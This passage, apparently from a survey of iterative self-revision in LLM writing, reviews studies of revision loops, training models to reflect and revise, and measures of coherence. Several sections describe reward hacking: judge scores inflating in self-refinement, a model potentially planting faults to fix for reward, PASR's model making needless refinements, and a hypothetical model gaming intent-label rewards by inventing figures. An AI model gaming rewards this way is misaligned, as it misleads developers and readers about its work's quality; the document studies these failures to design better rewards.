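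An edit plan resembles a set of labelled criticisms because it specifies what to change and therefore what to leave alone. However, the missing point came from the expert's list, whereas in the proposed loop the model has to find it. Citation support also fell even with a plan. For OpenAI's agent, the share of supported citations fell by 26 points with a plan and by 22 without one.

Chen and colleagues also found that asking for several missing points at once gave better coverage and less breakage than asking for one. A loop should therefore probably collect its criticisms and revise once, rather than after each one.

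A simpler safeguard is to have a program send the model only the paragraphs that need work and copy the others across unchanged, so the model can't alter them. A copied paragraph can still stop fitting the text around it, as the recommendation in the heating report did when paragraph 4 changed.

### When a revision pays

Whether a round of revision helps depends on how many faults there are to repair, as well as on how good the model is at repairing them. Let f be the share of paragraphs that are faulty, r the share of those that a round repairs, and b the share of sound paragraphs that it damages. Then

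net gain = f × r − (1 − f) × b.

A round of revision helps only if the damage rate b is smaller than r × f / (1 − f), where r is the repair rate and f is the share of paragraphs that are faulty. If a fifth of the paragraphs are faulty, the damage rate has to stay below a quarter of the repair rate. For example, a report of 20 paragraphs would have 4 faulty ones and 16 sound ones. If the model repairs 60 percent of the faulty paragraphs, it gains 2.4 sound paragraphs, but it loses the same number if it damages 15 percent of the sound ones.

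| Share of paragraphs faulty | Damage rate must stay below | Limit if 60% of faults get repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the repair rate | 60% |
| 20% | a quarter of the repair rate | 15% |
| 10% | a ninth | 6.7% |
| 5% | a nineteenth | 3.2% |

Here b includes the false alarms that lead to a bad rewrite as well as accidental damage to paragraphs that nobody criticised.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applies the same formula to short answers and measures the rates for 29 open models on reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Two of his results show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. In arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B began with 17 percent of its answers right. It repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 19 percent of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. In reading, Llama 3.1 70B began with 89 percent right.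 It also repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5 percent of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The wording of the request also mattered. On the reading test, instructions that pushed the model to change its answer did more harm than good, and a neutral instruction did the least harm. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) goes further by showing the model "a previous attempt", without saying whether it is right or asking for corrections, and having it solve the problem afresh. A comparable prompt for reports would show the model a paragraph and its intended purpose without suggesting that something must be wrong.

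Each question in these experiments has one right answer, whereas a paragraph can be partly repaired. Repairs and losses may also differ in importance. If losing a correct citation is twice as bad as leaving a clumsy transition, the damage term counts double. For a draft with a fifth of its paragraphs faulty, the limit on the damage rate then falls from a quarter of the repair rate to an eighth.

The accepting step of the loop can loosen these limits. Suppose the model compares the old and new versions, keeps 80 percent of the real repairs, and lets through only 20 percent of the damage. Repairs then outnumber losses as long as b × 0.2 is smaller than r × 0.8 × f / (1 − f), so the damage rate can be four times as high as before. If a fifth of the paragraphs are faulty, the damage rate only has to stay below the repair rate. This calculation assumes a good comparison, and a model may not be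 able to judge its own rewrite that well.

Another option is to decide in advance which texts to revise. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading test, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. But on causal reasoning, revising everything would have raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and the classifier was so cautious that it blocked every useful change. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory.

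The formula also ignores how much each fault matters. In the heating example, the first round of revision repaired two faults and created two more, a net gain of zero, but it exposed a false conclusion and so brought the report much closer to being right. A loop that rejects any version with as many faults as the last one would have discarded its most important repair.

### What happens over many rounds

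After each round of revision, the faulty paragraphs are those the model failed to repair plus those it has just damaged. If r and b stay the same from round to round, the formula predicts that f, the share of faulty paragraphs, moves towards b / (r + b), whatever the quality of the first draft. *Beyond Self-Consistency* describes repeated answers with the same kind of mathematical model, with a fix rate and a break rate at each step.

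The table shows the result for two invented drafts when each round repairs 40 percent of the faulty paragraphs and damages 5 percent of the sound ones.

| Share of paragraphs faulty | Weak draft | Good draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 30% | 5% |
| After round 1 | 21.5% | 7.8% |
| After round 2 | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| After round 3 | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Eventually | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The same loop improves a weak draft and makes a good one worse. Real rates won't stay constant, because models tend to fix the easy faults first and may then make little further improvement. They may also break less in later rounds. Over four rounds, breakage fell from 33 to 21 percent on average for three of the five research agents. Perplexity's agent, though, undid earlier repairs. It had made 90 percent of the requested changes after its first revision, but the fourth version of its report satisfied only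 66 percent of all the requests made so far.

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how quickly repeated revision settles down. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. They measured the change between versions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the next, then dividing by the length of the longer version.

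With the model's usual random variation, a curve describes the average change well:

change ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second, and so on. The number 0.0070 is a floor, the small amount of fiddling that goes on indefinitely. Above that floor, each revision changes about 60 percent less than the one before. The curve gives changes of 6.6 percent of the text in the first revision, 3.0 in the second, 1.6 in the third and 1.1 in the fourth. The fit is very close, although a curve with three adjustable numbers has an easy task with ten averaged points.

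Wu and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. They count a text as approximately converged when two revisions in a row each change less than 2 percent of it and alter its word count by less than 3 percent. By this rule, the abstracts converged after an average of 2.4 rounds, or 1.4 when the researchers switched off random variation. All 50 converged in both versions of the experiment, and so did 15 older abstracts from 2020.

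Convergence was easy here because the abstracts were short and already polished for a competitive conference, and the prompt told the model to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrase. A long report with paragraphs in the wrong order needs much more revision.

Convergence also doesn't mean that the text is good. In the invented table above, both drafts close 45 percent of the remaining distance to their final level each round, but one of them is getting worse. Wu and colleagues checked quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first and last versions of ten abstracts. It preferred the last version every time and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style.

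That result is hard to interpret. The judge's average conciseness score rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after the first revision, which changed the most text, and then to 5.0 over the later revisions, each of which changed far less. The small later edits may have been unusually valuable, or the judge may have scored the text higher simply because a model had polished it repeatedly. The study had no human readers, who could have settled this.

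A revision loop can also settle on a text that is plainly wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a word in a certain position. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 percent, but the weakest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did so in 17.4 percent. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word, and runs that did so were much less likely to recover. Hiding the earlier conversation changed how often models escaped the repetition, but didn't reliably help them finish the task.

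The best models can therefore follow exact instructions almost perfectly, at least for requirements that a program can count, so criticism is again more likely to be the weak point of the loop. Skill at revising also seems partly separate from skill at drafting. Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 76 percent of cases when revising its own drafts and in 81 to 85 percent when revising other models' drafts.

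### When the scores rise and the writing doesn't

A loop that accepts revisions based on a model's judgement can drift away from what readers want. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one model scored the essay and gave advice as the judge, then rewrote it as the author. Human graders, who had humanities degrees or taught humanities, scored the essays using the same written criteria without knowing which round each came from.

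With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the exception, with both sets of scores continuing to improve. On depth, detail and style, the human raters saw either no further gain after the first rewrite or a decline.

When the same model scored each essay separately, without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was largest when the author and the judge saw the same history, and it was no longer statistically significant when they saw different amounts of it. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

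When a model in the intent-aware loop compares two versions of a paragraph, it has already read the plan, the label, the rationale and its own criticism, so it knows what the new version is supposed to achieve. That knowledge may lead it to approve the revision. A safer comparison would use a fresh conversation, with the two versions unlabelled and in random order.

The experiment used models from 2023, and the effect was already weaker in GPT-4, whose scores from human raters were still rising in the later rounds. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) likewise found that larger models resist self-bias better, although some bias appeared in all six model families it tested. When models refined their own work, the text became more fluent and closer to their own style, but often no better at the task, such as translating accurately or including all the required concepts. Outside feedback reduced the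 bias.

The literary-translation study that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey of self-improvement found the same pattern. A revision that only adds linking words to a report could easily win a comparison on "coherence" if the judge gives more weight to those words than to the argument. This is a problem for measurement as well as for the revision loop.

### Choosing when to stop

Stopping when a pass finds no mismatch works only if the critic raises almost no false alarms. If a report has 20 sound paragraphs and the critic wrongly flags each one 5 percent of the time, the chance of a clean pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If it wrongly flags each one 20 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 percent, so the loop would keep revising a finished report until it reached its limit. A critic that misses most faults would instead stop the loop at once, even if the report still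 needed work.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* requires its coherence critic to justify every change it proposes and to give reasons when it finds nothing wrong. In the intent-aware loop, a criticism that the model can refute from the text shouldn't count as a mismatch. More passes would then end with no mismatches.

The rule of Wu and colleagues doesn't need a critic because it measures only how much the text changes. On a long report, that can be misleading. With 20 paragraphs of equal length, rewriting a third of one paragraph changes less than 2 percent of the report, so the rule would treat an important repair as no change. Moving a paragraph without editing it, however, can count as a change of up to 10 percent. Measuring change separately for each paragraph and recording moves separately would be more informative. Even then, one round without changes doesn't prove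 that the model has finished. With random variation on, 94 percent of the abstracts went through at least one revision without any change, but only 56 percent were unchanged in the last revision.

In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model checks each draft against written requirements, and the writer revises until a draft passes or it has made four revisions. If no draft passes, the system returns the one with the highest score. The six writing models tested averaged between 0.7 and 2.5 revisions. Returning the highest-scoring draft protects against a bad final round, but any bias in the scoring affects which draft is chosen, and picking the highest of five noisy scores favours a draft whose score was too high by chance.

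A low limit on rounds seems sensible for a report too, because the largest edits come early and the judge's scores become less trustworthy later. But one round may be too few, since the heating report needed a second round to fix problems the first had created. After the first full pass, the model could save effort and avoid needless damage by rereading only the paragraphs it has changed and those that depend on them. This would require a record of which paragraphs depend on which, and the flat list of labels doesn't include one.

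## Training models to reflect on and revise their writing

The loops described so far don't change the model's weights, so the prompt can only bring out the model's existing ability to revise. That ability may be weak for writing, because the finished texts that models learn from leave out the authors' revisions and purposes. Developers can instead train a model on examples of revision, or reward it for revising well.

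### Reasoning helps mathematics far more than writing

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much models gain from reasoning before they answer. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of open models on two writing benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Relative gain from reasoning | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | +1.2% | +0.8% | +0.3% |
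| HelloBench (long texts) | +0.7% | +0.4% | +0.7% |
| MATH 500 | +10.5% | +11.1% | +7.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +200.4% | +221.5% | +99.3% |

The percentage gains on AIME look large partly because the non-reasoning models scored only 21 to 44 out of 100. But the contrast is just as clear in points, with gains of 44 to 49 on AIME and less than one on either writing benchmark. Larger gains are possible on the writing benchmarks, since later training raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 12 points.

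To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the models' reasoning steps into five types. In mathematics, the models often verified a result or backtracked from a mistake, which helped them reach the right answer. In writing, they mostly planned by setting subgoals and hardly ever verified or backtracked.

This doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the small gains. Much of what makes writing good can't be checked against a definite answer, as a mathematics problem can. But some faults can be checked, such as a repeated point, a wrong citation or a part of the request that the writer ignored, so Liu and colleagues trained a model to look for them.

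### Turning a judge's feedback into reflection

They began with creative writing tasks and questions that call for a report, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write scoring criteria for each. They kept the tasks on which Qwen3-30B fell furthest short of a reference answer, 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training on example inputs and outputs) and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. They produced the SFT examples as follows:

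1. A writer model drafts an answer.
2. A judge model scores the draft against the criteria and explains what is wrong with it.
3. The writer turns this feedback into a passage of reflection. Its instructions are to present every problem as its own discovery, with phrases such as "Wait, I notice that", and never to mention the feedback. It also has to spell out each change, with the text before and after.
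4. The writer revises the answer.
5. The judge scores the new version. The reflection goes into the training example only if the score has risen.
6. The cycle repeats until the answer reaches a target score or the process reaches its limit of three rounds.

The finished example presents the first draft and the successful reflections as the model's reasoning, followed by the final answer. A smaller model, such as Qwen3-8B, then learns through SFT to produce the whole sequence by itself.

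In one case, the model plans an anniversary week for a shopping centre. On reflection, it notices that a light show and a celebrity appearance are scheduled for the same plaza at the same time, and moves the light show to the evening. Each event was fine by itself, so checking one section at a time would have missed the conflict.

The trained model works without a judge, but all the criticism used in training came from one. The judge worked from written criteria and, according to the paper's account of its costs, was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the student. The method is therefore consistent with the evidence that models struggle to find their own mistakes. It moves external feedback from revision to training, so a developer pays for it only once. The judge's work on the training examples cost $52.

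The method is also small. It used 8,000 tasks, far fewer than the successful training in Kamoi and colleagues' survey often needed.

In the reflections, the writer "notices" a problem only because the judge has just pointed it out. A student trained on such passages might learn to find problems, or it might learn only to write "Wait, I notice that" before complaining about something harmless. The reinforcement learning stage is meant to encourage the first and discourage the second.

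### Rewarding useful reflections

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's answers a score, called a reward, and makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Liu and colleagues' reward has two parts, both judged by DeepSeek-V3.1.

The answer reward, Rₐ, is 1 if the model's answer is better than a strong reference answer, 0.5 if the two are equally good, and 0 if the model's is worse.

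The process reward, Rₚ, applies three checks to each reflection:

- Is the problem real and worth fixing?
- Does the proposed change fit the scoring criteria?
- Does the final answer carry out the change?

A reflection scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 if it fails any of them. Rₚ is the average over all the reflections. The total reward is then

R = 0.25 × Rₐ + 0.75 × Rₚ, if Rₐ is greater than 0, and

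R = 0, if Rₐ is 0.

The condition is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. If good reflections always earned points, the model could plant small faults in its draft, then find and fix them for reward, however poor the final report was. With the condition, the model earns nothing for its reflections if its report loses to the reference.

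This protection is weaker than it looks, because the process reward has three times the weight of the answer reward and a tie is enough to unlock it. The formula gives these totals:

| Model's answer compared with the reference | All reflections pass | Half pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Equally good | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that ties with the reference earns 0.875 if its reflections are faultless, while one that beats the reference earns 0.25 if only some of its reflections pass. If none pass, the better answer earns less than one that loses to the reference. The model therefore has a stronger incentive to write faultless reflections than to write a good answer. In this experiment the two seem to have improved together, since both parts of the reward rose throughout training, as did scores on separate benchmarks.

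### How much the reflections contributed

Liu and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-8B to separate the effects. One version learned by distillation, which means it was trained on the reasoning and answers of a larger model, Qwen3-30B, without any added reflections.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench (out of 100) | Quality of research reports (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.84 | 5.98 |
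| SFT on the final answers only | 76.70 | 6.60 |
| Distillation | 78.82 | 6.60 |
| SFT with reflections | 80.71 | 7.19 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.42 | 6.86 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 | 7.25 |
| SFT with reflections, then reinforcement learning | 82.22 | 7.46 |
| The same, with the process reward | 83.80 | 7.80 |

The full method brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to GPT-5, which scored 85.87 and 7.98. But distillation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, without reflection, accounts for 8.4 of the 12 points gained on WritingBench. The reflections and the process reward together added the other 3.6.

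Even that share is hard to attribute to the reflections alone. The distilled model learned from unrevised answers, so the version with reflections also had better answers to imitate. Training on the revised answers alone scored four points lower than training with the reflections, but it also removed the planning from the reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the revised answers and the planning, and remove only the reflections.

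The process reward improved the reflections themselves. On WritingBench, the average process score rose from 0.586 after SFT to 0.660 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.805 with the process reward. If these are averages of +1 and −1, the share of reflections that passed all three checks rose from 79 to 83 and then 90 percent. Some of this gain was expected, because the test used the same checks as the reward. But the model's reasoning was also about 20 percent shorter than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the higher score didn't come from reflecting more.

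None of the scores measures coherence separately. Liu and colleagues sorted the helpful revisions into three groups. In research reports, 24 percent brought the text closer to the user's request, 35 percent corrected facts or logic, and 41 percent were "quality enhancement", which combines coherence with clarity, completeness and depth. On WritingBench, quality enhancement made up 70 percent, so better coherence could account for a large part of the gain or almost none of it.

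Reflection can also identify a real weakness that the model then fixes badly. In a report on vaccine safety, the model's reflection correctly identifies that the draft dismissed critics' figures without answering them. The revision responds with death rates attributed to the "Vaccine Safety Data Sheet (VSD)" of the CDC, the US public health agency. The CDC's VSD is actually the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring project, so the model at least got the source's name wrong. In the paper's illustration, this revision raises the report's depth score from 7 to 9.

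### Training on reports with the intents removed

R2-Write's reflections don't use intent labels. Zhao and colleagues did train models on labelled reports, although without any criticism or revision. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 1,000 scientific questions with its intents written into the text, and then fine-tuned three small models on the results in three ways:

- In the explicit version, the student learns from the reports with their tags and rationales.
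- In the implicit version, the researchers delete the tags first, so the student sees only an ordinary report.
- In the multiview version, the student sees each report four times, with both kinds of tag, only paragraph tags, only citation tags, and none. Zhao and colleagues cut the number of training steps to keep the amount of computation equal.

For comparison, ordinary SFT used reports that Gemini wrote for the same questions without intents. The table shows overall scores on SQA-CS-V2, the benchmark of scientific questions. "Tags" means the prompt asked the trained model to state its intents as it wrote.

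| Training | Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 80.7 | 66.4 | 80.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | Plain | 83.2 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary SFT | Tags | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Implicit | Plain | 86.7 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| Implicit | Tags | 87.1 | 87.8 | 85.2 |
| Explicit | Tags | 88.0 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Multiview | Tags | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.0 |

The paper's headline gain for small models, 12.3 points, is the average difference between the multiview models and untrained ones. Much of it comes from Llama, which gained 18 points from ordinary SFT alone. The multiview models scored 4.6 points higher on average than the ordinary SFT models, but only they had a prompt that asked for intents. When the ordinary SFT models received that prompt too, the difference shrank to 2.7 points.

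The most informative result comes from the implicit models, which scored 2.2 points higher on average than ordinary SFT models when both were given a plain prompt, even though neither their training data nor their output contained tags. Stating intents must have made Gemini's reports better training examples, and the student models learned the improvement from the finished text without being given the purpose of each paragraph.

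As with the large models, the improvement was in the citations. For Qwen3-8B, citation precision rose from 85.8 to 93.7 and citation recall from 73.9 to 83.9, while the scores for key points and for staying on topic fell slightly.

When prompted for intents, Llama scored 87.8 after implicit training, which hides the tags, and 85.8 after explicit training, which shows them. Learning to write the tags may have interfered with learning to write the report. For Qwen3-4B, though, explicit training was better by 2.3 points, so neither method is clearly better overall.

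This suggests another use for the intent-aware loop. A developer could run it in advance on a large model, with as many rounds and outside checks as necessary, keep only the reports that actually improved, delete the labels and criticisms, and train a small model on those reports. The small model would then write in a single pass, avoiding the extra computation of revising and the risk of making a good draft worse.

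Zhao and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-8B models on DeepScholar Bench. The organization score rose from 59 without training to 68 for both the explicit and implicit models, but only to 60 for the multiview model. This seems to be the best sign in the paper that intents can improve structure.

However, there is no result for ordinary SFT, so the gain may have nothing to do with intents. It is also strange that the students scored so much higher than their teacher, Gemini, whose best score was about 63. The judge may be responding to something other than what the students learned from Gemini.

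### Teaching the whole process in stages

Revision can also be a fixed stage of training, as in *SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025; later in Findings of ACL, July 2026). Wu and colleagues built a group of GPT-4o agents that divide the work of writing. Some discuss the plan and assign key ideas and word counts to paragraphs. For each paragraph, one agent thinks through the content and another writes the text. A checker then reviews every paragraph for faults in logic, clarity or fit with the planned structure, and an editor revises the ones that need it.

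This takes 30 to 40 calls to the model for each text. To reduce the number of calls, Wu and colleagues ran the agents on 4,000 writing requests and used the results to train Qwen2.5-7B to plan, write and refine in three passes. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two outputs.

The model wrote 5 plans for a request, 4 drafts from each plan and 3 refinements of each draft, which gave 60 finished texts. Another model scored these texts to find the better outputs. A plan's score was the average score of the 12 finished texts that came from it, so a plan that looked sensible but led to poor writing scored badly.

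| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WritingBench (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 7.43 |
| SFT on the finished texts only | 8.21 |
| SFT on all three stages | 8.47 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 8.51 |

Training on the finished texts alone produced about three-quarters of the gain from SFT. In R2-Write, training on the final answers alone produced a little over half of the gain. Along with Zhao and colleagues' implicit models, these results suggest that a student model can get much of the benefit of planning and revision without learning to do either.

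Learning the stages added another 0.26 points, but Wu and colleagues never removed only the refining stage, so it may have contributed most of that gain or none of it. The elaborate search for better plans and drafts added just 0.04 points.

In training, the student also learned the agents' tendency to write at length even when the task was short. It scored 6.3 on criteria about length, compared with 7.5 for the original model.

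Wu and colleagues warn that the small model that scores WritingBench might be swayed by particular words or sentences, a concern that applies equally to R2-Write's scores. They therefore had three annotators compare SuperWriter with another model of the same size on about 200 real requests. The annotators preferred SuperWriter, though ties were common. In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026), SuperWriter had the highest overall score among seven systems on a set of criteria for stories, but a baseline that wrote without planning came first for both clarity and coherence on a second measure. The paper treats this second result only as a tendency.

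### Learning when to revise

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained models to decide for themselves whether to revise, and to do it in the middle of their reasoning, whereas SuperWriter always revises after a full draft. With their method, proactive self-refinement (PASR), the model can stop at any point, mark a passage as a refinement of something it wrote earlier, and continue from the corrected version. This can prevent an early mistake from affecting the reasoning that follows.

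The reward has three parts: using the right format, accuracy, and whether refining helped. To calculate the third, Han and colleagues compare the refined answer with several answers that the model gives to the same question without refining. The reward is +1 if the refined answer is clearly more accurate than their average, −1 if it is clearly less accurate, and −0.5 if there is little difference, to discourage needless changes.

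| Average score on ten benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Prompt to refine while answering | 40.2 | 51.4 |
| SFT on examples of refining | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (PASR) | 61.7 | 69.1 |

Prompting these models to refine their answers while generating them made their results much worse. SFT helped one model slightly and made the other worse, and only reinforcement learning improved both. SFT worked much better in R2-Write, perhaps because Liu and colleagues trained and tested on similar kinds of writing, whereas Han and colleagues trained on general questions and tested on mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and short summaries. A model that learns to revise science reports may likewise be poor at revising legal ones.

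Han and colleagues also examined when the model revises. The original model got 267 of 384 sampled questions wrong, and they report that PASR corrected 235 of these while leaving nearly all the right answers alone. That would raise accuracy from 30 to about 92 percent, which is hard to reconcile with average gains of six to eight points on the benchmarks, so the benchmark results are the safer guide to how much PASR helps.

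None of the benchmarks involves long texts, where the best time to revise may be different. In the heating report, a model could detect an undefined term halfway through paragraph 2 and define it there. But it could not yet detect that paragraph 4 would undermine the recommendation in paragraph 5. A long report probably needs both small repairs during writing and a check of the structure once the draft is complete.

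### The danger of rewarding labels

Han and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which credited the model for every refinement, whether or not it helped. The average score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61.7 to 56.2, almost back to where it had started, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 75 to 53. The model had learned to make unnecessary refinements because they were rewarded.

A reward for intent labels could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a separate classifier gives a paragraph its planned label. The easiest way to get this reward is to plan more paragraphs of the catch-all "exposition". The model could also start each comparison with "By contrast", regardless of what followed, or invent a price for gas so that the comparison in the heating report had two sides. It might avoid giving a paragraph two purposes, even where a good writer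 would.

Such a reward also can't train a model to put its paragraphs in the right order. If the classifier scores each paragraph separately, shuffling the report doesn't change the total, so a model could reach a perfect score without organising its reports any better.

Training on a judge's scores would also worsen the score inflation that repeated revision can already cause, because the model would learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. R2-Write's condition would help, since a report worse than the reference would get no reward for its labels. But if labels replaced reflections in its reward formula, a report that only tied with the reference and matched every label would still get a much higher reward than a better report that matched half of them.

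It would be safer not to reward the labels themselves. The model could use them to find and repair faults, and a judge who had seen neither the labels nor the plan would then compare the whole revised report with one that the same model wrote without labels. The model would earn a reward only if the revised report was better. PASR likewise scores refinements by their effect on the final output, and SuperWriter's search scores plans the same way. Before training begins, the developer could also shuffle the paragraphs of some good reports. If the judge scores the shuffled versions as highly as the originals, the reward isn't measuring organisation.

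## Measuring whether a text has become more coherent

No automatic measure reliably shows whether revision has made a long report more coherent. The older measures are based mostly on neighbouring sentences. LLM judges can read the whole text, but they agree with people only moderately. Testing the intent-aware loop would therefore require several hundred human judgements for each comparison.

### Tracking what a text is about

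According to centering theory in linguistics, readers follow a text more easily when neighbouring sentences keep attention on the same thing. The entity grid, a measure by Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata, builds on this idea. A program makes a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing in the text. Each cell records whether that person or thing is the sentence's subject, its object, present in some other role, or absent. A model then learns which changes from one row to the next are typical of well-ordered texts.

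DiscoScore, from 2023, uses a pretrained language model to compare the focus of a text with that of a human-written reference. Li and colleagues teach both measures as applications of centering theory. Neither checks whether the reasoning is valid. For example, "The boiler is cheaper to run than the pump, so buy the pump" stays focused on the same two things, but its conclusion doesn't follow.

The standard test of such measures, described in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020), is to distinguish a news article from 20 versions of it with the sentences in random order. This task is much easier than finding a definition that comes three paragraphs too late, because a random shuffle breaks nearly every link in the text. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) shuffles blocks of sentences instead, but it covers texts of at most 512 words and warns that shuffling can't test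 much of what makes a text coherent.

### Similar sentences in the wrong order

A simpler measure turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity between neighbouring sentences. A sudden change of subject lowers the score, but the order of an argument hardly affects it. Similarity is the same in both directions, so reversing the order of a report's sentences doesn't change its score.

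A bad order can even score higher than a good one. In this invented example, each number is how many main words a sentence shares with the one before it, a simple stand-in for similarity.

| Sensible order | Shared words | Bad order | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coefficient of performance is heat delivered divided by electricity used. | – | The boiler is therefore cheaper to run. | – |
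| The pump has a coefficient of performance of 3. | 2 | The boiler's heat costs about 9 pence. | 1 |
| With electricity at 30 pence a unit, the pump's heat costs 10 pence. | 1 | With electricity at 30 pence a unit, the pump's heat costs 10 pence. | 3 |
| The boiler's heat costs about 9 pence. | 3 | The coefficient of performance is heat delivered divided by electricity used. | 2 |
| The boiler is therefore cheaper to run. | 1 | The pump has a coefficient of performance of 3. | 2 |
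| Total | 7 | Total | 8 |

The bad version opens with its conclusion and ends with a figure that the calculation needed earlier.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar blind spot in a measure that uses embeddings to compare a whole collection of texts with human writing. The researchers damaged 500 short passages in nine ways, such as shuffling the sentences or reversing cause and effect. As a control, they paraphrased the same passages without changing the meaning. The measure gave the shuffled passages and the paraphrases the same score, −0.3. A score near zero means that the texts differ from human writing no more than two samples of human writing differ from each other.

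Their own measure uses the internal states of a 27-billion-parameter model that has received a prompt about coherence. The shuffled passages scored 358 and the paraphrases 6. Reversing cause and effect was harder to detect and scored only 26. The measure applies to collections of texts, so it can't show which of two versions of a report is better. But the paraphrase control would be useful in any test of revision, because a measure that responds to all rewriting would count every revision as a change in coherence.

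### How well LLM judges agree with people

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with human experts on research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts. The texts averaged about 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, the judges matched the experts 56 percent of the time on average and 67 percent at best. Random guessing between two texts would match them about 50 percent of the time.

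The part of the benchmark closest to coherence is a set of surveys that experts ranked by structure. The judges received either a plain prompt or one with scoring criteria, reference material, or both.

| Agreement with experts on structure (%) | Plain prompt | With criteria | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 71 | 80 | 82 | 50 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69 | 73 | 81 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71 | 63 | 80 | 71 |
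| Kimi-K2.6 | 65 | 74 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 72 | 31 | 15 |

Some judges can evidently assess structure fairly well, but a change of instructions can make them much less accurate. The surveys cover only 41 topics and average almost 29,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues counted it as an error when a judge missed a tie or gave no valid answer, for example because the prompt was too long, which may explain why some scores are far below 50. The four judges they tested for the effect of length also tended to assess structure less accurately as the surveys got longer.

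Zhao and colleagues found that organization scores hardly changed on average when models stated their intents. The judge that gave those scores has a similar record, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 71 percent of pairs, according to *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025). The average could therefore hide a small improvement or decline.

People often disagree too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Two experts who read the same pair agreed 58 percent of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time. The 68 percent figure is uncertain because there were only ten pairs, but the experts disagreed often enough that a judge should not be expected to agree with them 100 percent of the time.

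Agreement between judges can also be misleading, since models may agree because they all leave out a reasonable reading of the text. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026) examined the marking of Thai law essays. Three leading models agreed with one another far more (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the human examiners did (0.36). The examiners had split over how to mark a correct answer that left out a decisive legal citation, and none of the 26 models took the minority's view.

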